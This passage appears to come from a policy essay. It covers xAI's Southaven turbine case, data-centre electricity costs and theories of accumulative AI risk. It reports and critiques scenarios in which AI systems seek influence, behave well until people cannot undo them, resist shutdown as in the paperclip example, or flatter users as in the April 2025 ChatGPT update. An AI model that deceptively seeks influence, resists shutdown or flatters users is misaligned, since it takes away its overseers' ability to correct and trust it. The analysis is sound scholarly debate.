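After the case reached court, Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon official both said that stopping the turbines would threaten US leadership in AI, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Pentagon was also an xAI customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Grok supports military operations and that only the executive branch may decide when to enforce federal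 law.

*EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed that request in July. Yet in January the EPA had said that turbines like these do need permits. Judge Brown refused the request and wrote that the national security concerns were not relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. National security might justify running turbines in a hurry, but temporary power doesn't have to be dirty, since 14 of the turbines had controls that the manufacturer says can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit.

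### Who pays after 2026

Electricity customers have had more success than Southaven's residents. Nobody would sue over $7.80 a month, but the bill arrives every month, and the monitor publishes an estimate of how much data centres add to it. Politicians could therefore campaign on the cost without first proving that it existed. In November, data centres influenced many voters' choices.

Officials of both parties now say households should not pay. In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to arrange their own power or buy it in a separate auction with 15-year contracts, which would leave them with the cost if they never opened.

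PJM instead planned to address its shortage with a single purchase of about 6,800 MW of new supply, spreading the cost across all customers in each zone. On 29 September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission suspended the plan for five months, saying that this division of costs "may be unjust and unreasonable". The Energy Department also filed a statement that large users must pay. The Energy News Beat estimates that the purchase could cost up to $1.38 billion a year, which would add about $1.70 a month to a household's bill on the assumptions used above. PJM said it would submit a revised plan by the end of October.

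At the state level, New Jersey's legislature ordered the study by Lahvis and colleagues after average bills rose by 17% to 20% in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues concluded that data centres should bear the costs and risks of serving them, and a 2026 law lets the state begin many of the changes needed. New York adopted a moratorium on new data centres, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Суд разрешил продолжить иск против xAI из-за 35 газовых турбин дата-центра Colossus* (2026). The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS has warned that local opposition, which has already helped stop some large projects, could make data centres harder to finance.

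This response is fairly quick compared with Meta's seven years, but it mostly addresses future costs. The auctions have already fixed capacity prices until May 2029, and a fairer rule for the next purchase would not return the $29.4 billion. New power plants will also take years to build, whoever pays for them.

Southaven families get no monthly bill that shows how much the turbines harm them, and no independent monitor publishes an estimate. The residents depend on a lawsuit, and any civil penalties would go to the US Treasury. In May the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continues, but Judge Brown had not ruled by the end of October. The last turbine has to stop by 14 July 2027 anyway, so an order after that date would not reduce anyone's exposure to the exhaust.

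## Whether small harms can add up to societal collapse

Turbine exhaust and higher electricity bills hurt the people who live with them, but neither threatens to bring down a society. Some researchers argue that enough harms of this size could, if together they weakened the systems people rely on in an emergency. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

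"Unrecoverable" is a high standard. Kasirzadeh uses "existential risks" to mean risks of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Ten years of higher prices and falling trust in doctors would not count if people could later repair the damage.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the more familiar decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. Someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

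| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing limited disruption |
| Spread | Quickly, to almost every part of society | Along particular connections, such as from power grids to banks |
| Course | Acceleration that nothing stops | A slow loss of the ability to recover, then a trigger |

The two hypotheses call for different precautions, and Kasirzadeh wants both. Central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, would guard against a decisive catastrophe. A network of monitors in different sectors would guard against an accumulative one by sharing data and watching for dangerous combinations.

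### From a small fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh describes the path to collapse in four steps taken from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The first is a perturbation, or disturbance, such as a bug in a model that other software depends on. AI clearly causes disturbances, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The disturbance then spreads. One of Kasirzadeh's examples is a power station failure, which can bring down much of a grid, as happened in North America and Europe in 2003. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. So an AI failure could spread through a growing number of connections, although we can't infer from this how far it would spread.

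Amplification makes the disturbance grow as it spreads. One AI system's mistake may become another's input, or the effects may feed back and worsen the original problem. Kasirzadeh cites research on networks in which local failures overload other parts. This research supports the mechanism, but it may apply less well to societies, because people can improvise when the phones stop working and a network of machines can't.

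The last step is a transition, in which the system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, which would turn serious damage into a collapse. The research behind this step deals largely with climate and other natural systems, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate where a threshold for society might lie. The evidence therefore gets weaker at each step.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. By then AI has made manipulation, hacking, surveillance and discrimination routine, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer know whom to believe, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

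| Part of the scenario | What evidence supports | What the scenario stipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Governments have used spyware against politicians in Greece and activists in Poland | Surveillance nearly everywhere, which silences dissent |
| Work | Hiring of young people has weakened in some jobs exposed to AI | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 |
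| Cyberattacks | AI models have broken into outside systems | One attack blacks out three continents |
| Distrust | AI can produce convincing fake video and audio | Distrust so deep that governments cannot work together |
| Outcome | Blackouts and market crashes do great damage | Society may never recover |

The scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis because its trigger is so large. If the accumulated harms matter as much as Kasirzadeh thinks, a fairly modest shock should be enough to bring down a weakened society. An attack that cut the power on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To show what the earlier harms contributed, Kasirzadeh would need to describe a healthy society facing the same attack and explain why it recovers.

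Capture plays only a small role in this story. Governments fail to introduce an adequate basic income for people who lose their jobs, partly because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it. That might be regulatory capture, but Kasirzadeh doesn't argue that industry influence is what stops society from correcting its problems.

### When people get what they measure

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning will make it much easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. For example, a campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which ones win votes for a candidate, but no such test shows which ones help voters decide whether the candidate deserves to win.

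Institutions pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to customers, and police forces try to reduce complaints as a proxy for keeping people safe. Christiano expects that if AI pursues these proxies hard enough, meeting them will no longer serve the real goals. Companies would eventually profit mostly from "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft", and police would suppress complaints and hide their failures.

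In this account, companies seeking profit capture regulators because influencing them may be cheaper than making a better product. Something close to epistemic capture does more lasting damage. Once companies, police forces and legislators all use AI to make their results look good, voters can no longer see what needs fixing. Racing makes this harder to stop because any country that slows down would, Christiano expects, fall behind economically and militarily.

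The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a small real example of a proxy (users' approval) diverging from its goal (useful answers). OpenAI soon withdrew it, and Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. He expects them to fail later, when the systems become too complex for people to understand and the repairs themselves depend on AI that is pursuing measurable goals. The argument depends mostly on that prediction, and a single successful repair in 2025 is little evidence for or against it.

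The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, because a system that wants influence has a good reason to score well. These systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes, because nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" by then would be an AI that opposed undoing them. This ending depends on AI systems turning against people, so it can't follow from small harms alone.

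In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that society could stay partly broken for long. He argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and largely reverse problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control of nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, and said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

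Christiano also points out that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never experience a medium-sized one that alarms them into preparing for a large one. A high correction rate for visible faults is still better than a low one, but it doesn't prove that a society could handle faults it has not yet seen.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Voting matters too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

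If AI could do most of the work, companies would need fewer workers and governments would depend less on taxing wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might still hold elections, but it would have less to lose by ignoring voters. This could happen without anyone planning it, if each company and government just chose the cheaper or more effective option.

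Capture matters much more here than in the other two accounts, because it spreads problems from one part of society to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws help them earn more. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as a precedent and note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation. They also argue that those who lose out have less and less money and bargaining power to resist with.

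If AI took most jobs, the usual remedy would be for the government to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This could make the dependence worse, because people would rely for their living on a government that needed very little from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since the remedy protects people from the economy only as long as the state acts in their interest.

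The argument is plausible as a warning, and the oil states are evidence for part of it. But a government with oil money still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets, so no existing state shows what would happen if that need disappeared. The labour share that Kulveit and colleagues cite had also remained stable for over a century. A sustained fall would be among the clearest signs that the process they describe had begun.

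This path to disaster may also involve few recognisable harms. A company pays less for accounting, a lonely person gets a patient companion, and a ministry answers letters faster. Dependence on AI accumulates, and people may welcome each increase. They could end up rich but powerless, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as an existential catastrophe even if society had not collapsed.

### Three ways for harm to accumulate

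The simplest way for harms to accumulate is by addition. If a flaw in an AI product costs each of 130 million US households $10 a month, the total is $15.6 billion a year. That is more than enough to justify a lawsuit or a new rule, but it is only about 0.05% of the US economy's annual output of roughly $30 trillion. A hundred such flaws would cost about 5%, comparable to a bad recession, and countries recover from recessions. Addition can produce very large damage without bringing a society anywhere near collapse.

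Harms can also interact, doing more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. PJM's capacity price rose so steeply because demand from data centres grew while power companies were struggling to build plants. The damage from interactions also grows quickly with the number of problems. If five problems each cause 10 units of damage and each of the ten pairs adds 5 more, the total is 100. With ten problems there are 45 pairs, and the total is 325. But one problem can also ease another, as when a weak economy reduces demand for electricity.

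Accumulating harm is most dangerous when it damages the means of correction. In the simple stock model, harm settles at a/r, where a is the new harm per period and r is the correction rate. If there is no harm at first, a is 10 and r is 0.1, the stock rises towards 100 and passes 80 in period 16.

We can now add a threshold at 80. Beyond it, courts are so backlogged, and people trust official findings so little, that r falls to 0.02. The stock then tends towards 500 instead of 100, although new harm still arrives at the same rate.

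| Period | Stock if r stays at 0.1 | Stock if r falls to 0.02 after passing 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81 | 81 |
| 17 | 83 | 90 |
| 20 | 88 | 114 |
| 30 | 96 | 185 |
| 50 | 99 | 289 |
| 100 | 100 | 423 |

An observer in period 17 would see little sign of what had happened. The stock has reached 90 instead of 83, a difference that a bad year could easily explain.

The same model can show how a trigger works. If a is 7, the stock settles at 70, below the threshold. A shock that adds 15 units takes it over the threshold to 85, so r falls and the stock starts climbing towards 350. If a were 5, the stock would settle at 50, and the same shock would take it only to 65, after which it would gradually return to 50. The core of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that earlier harm can decide whether a society recovers from a later shock.

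Getting back below the threshold is much harder than staying below it. While r remains at 0.02, the stock will fall below 80 only if new harm drops below 1.6 per period, less than a quarter of its old rate of 7. Capture could make crossing the threshold more likely by lowering r before the stock reaches 80.

Even so, the model does not produce a collapse. If people restored r to 0.1, the stock would return to 70. For a collapse to be unrecoverable, something would also have to prevent people from ever rebuilding the courts, hiring more inspectors or starting again with new institutions. The crisis in the model also depends on invented numbers. With a at 10 and a threshold of 120, the stock would level off at 100 and the crisis would never come.

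### Objections to the hypothesis

Benefits accumulate as well as harms, and counting only the harms would make almost any technology look ruinous. AI may help doctors find tumours, engineers find security flaws and regulators find biased hiring software, and some of these uses would directly raise the correction rate. In the model, doubling r to 0.2 would keep the stock well below the threshold at 80. But benefits don't simply cancel harms, since curing a disease doesn't repair a court system that has stopped working.

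Societies also adapt, and past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but it is also an example of recovery. Scientists had vaccines within about a year, partly because the same connections let them share what they knew.

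Until someone measures the threshold, nobody can say how close society is to it, and a government can't tell whether the next small harm will matter a lot or very little. Kasirzadeh leaves the measurement to other work and suggests combining expert opinion, historical trends and regular monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues also list finding the tipping points as an open research question.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because society is complex. Better monitoring and computer simulations could test and refine the idea. This is a good reason to study accumulation, but it isn't evidence that accumulation ends in collapse. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but both could be very unlikely.

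A deeper problem is that the hypothesis can fit almost any bad news. A fall in trust can count as eroding resilience, and even a recovery can count as one of the temporary ones that Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for. The hypothesis is testable only if some observation would count against it, and recovery times may provide one. In the stock model, half the effect of a one-off shock disappears within seven periods when r is 0.1, but this takes 35 periods when r is 0.02. If resilience is eroding, societies should therefore take longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size. The hypothesis should lose support if recovery times stay the same or get shorter while AI spreads.

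*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out what a full argument would have to prove. A hazardous use of AI has to affect the real world, the effects have to spread widely, attempts to stop them have to fail, and the result has to be a catastrophe for civilisation. Recovery then has to fail too, in a way that makes the loss permanent. Evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the next. If there are six steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 26%. At 50% each, it is under 2%.

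Those percentages are invented, and they cover only one path. Several unlikely paths could add up to a considerable risk. But the calculation shows why even strong evidence of widespread harm is only weak evidence of coming collapse. Someone can also reject the prediction of collapse and still want governments to act, because a loss of $15.6 billion a year is worth preventing whether or not it brings society closer to a threshold.

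### The case for resilience

RAND (2026), a US policy research organisation, defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on making the models themselves safe. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which should leave some time to prepare.

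Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform to keep working. This view partly answers Kasirzadeh. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of the three had already proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks.

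Resilience might mean that engineers can still run a power grid by hand, or that a consumer agency has enough staff to handle a sudden rise in complaints. In the model, such spare capacity would keep r from falling when the stock of harm is high. It would help much less against the superintelligence in the decisive hypothesis, which might defeat any defence people had prepared.

Resilience also takes time to build. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and objects to giving "speculative" risks a low priority. If the group is right about the speed, institutions may not finish their reforms before they need them. That is a reason to start sooner, and perhaps to slow AI, rather than to give up on resilience.

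Governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the same "normal technology" camp, attributes this to a sluggish federal government and to officials finding it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than changes across society. Olson's theory suggests another reason: a better-staffed regulator would help everyone a little, but any company it might investigate would have a strong reason to object.

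Private money may fill part of the gap. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. The magazine asked more than 50 experts what AI resilience means and found no agreement, which leaves funders a lot of room to define it. A foundation tied to a developer could pay for excellent work on backup systems and still neglect research into the developer's own products, which would be a mild form of epistemic capture. Public funding for some of the same research would reduce that risk. The extra inspectors and better data would also repair ordinary harms sooner, even if a collapse never came.
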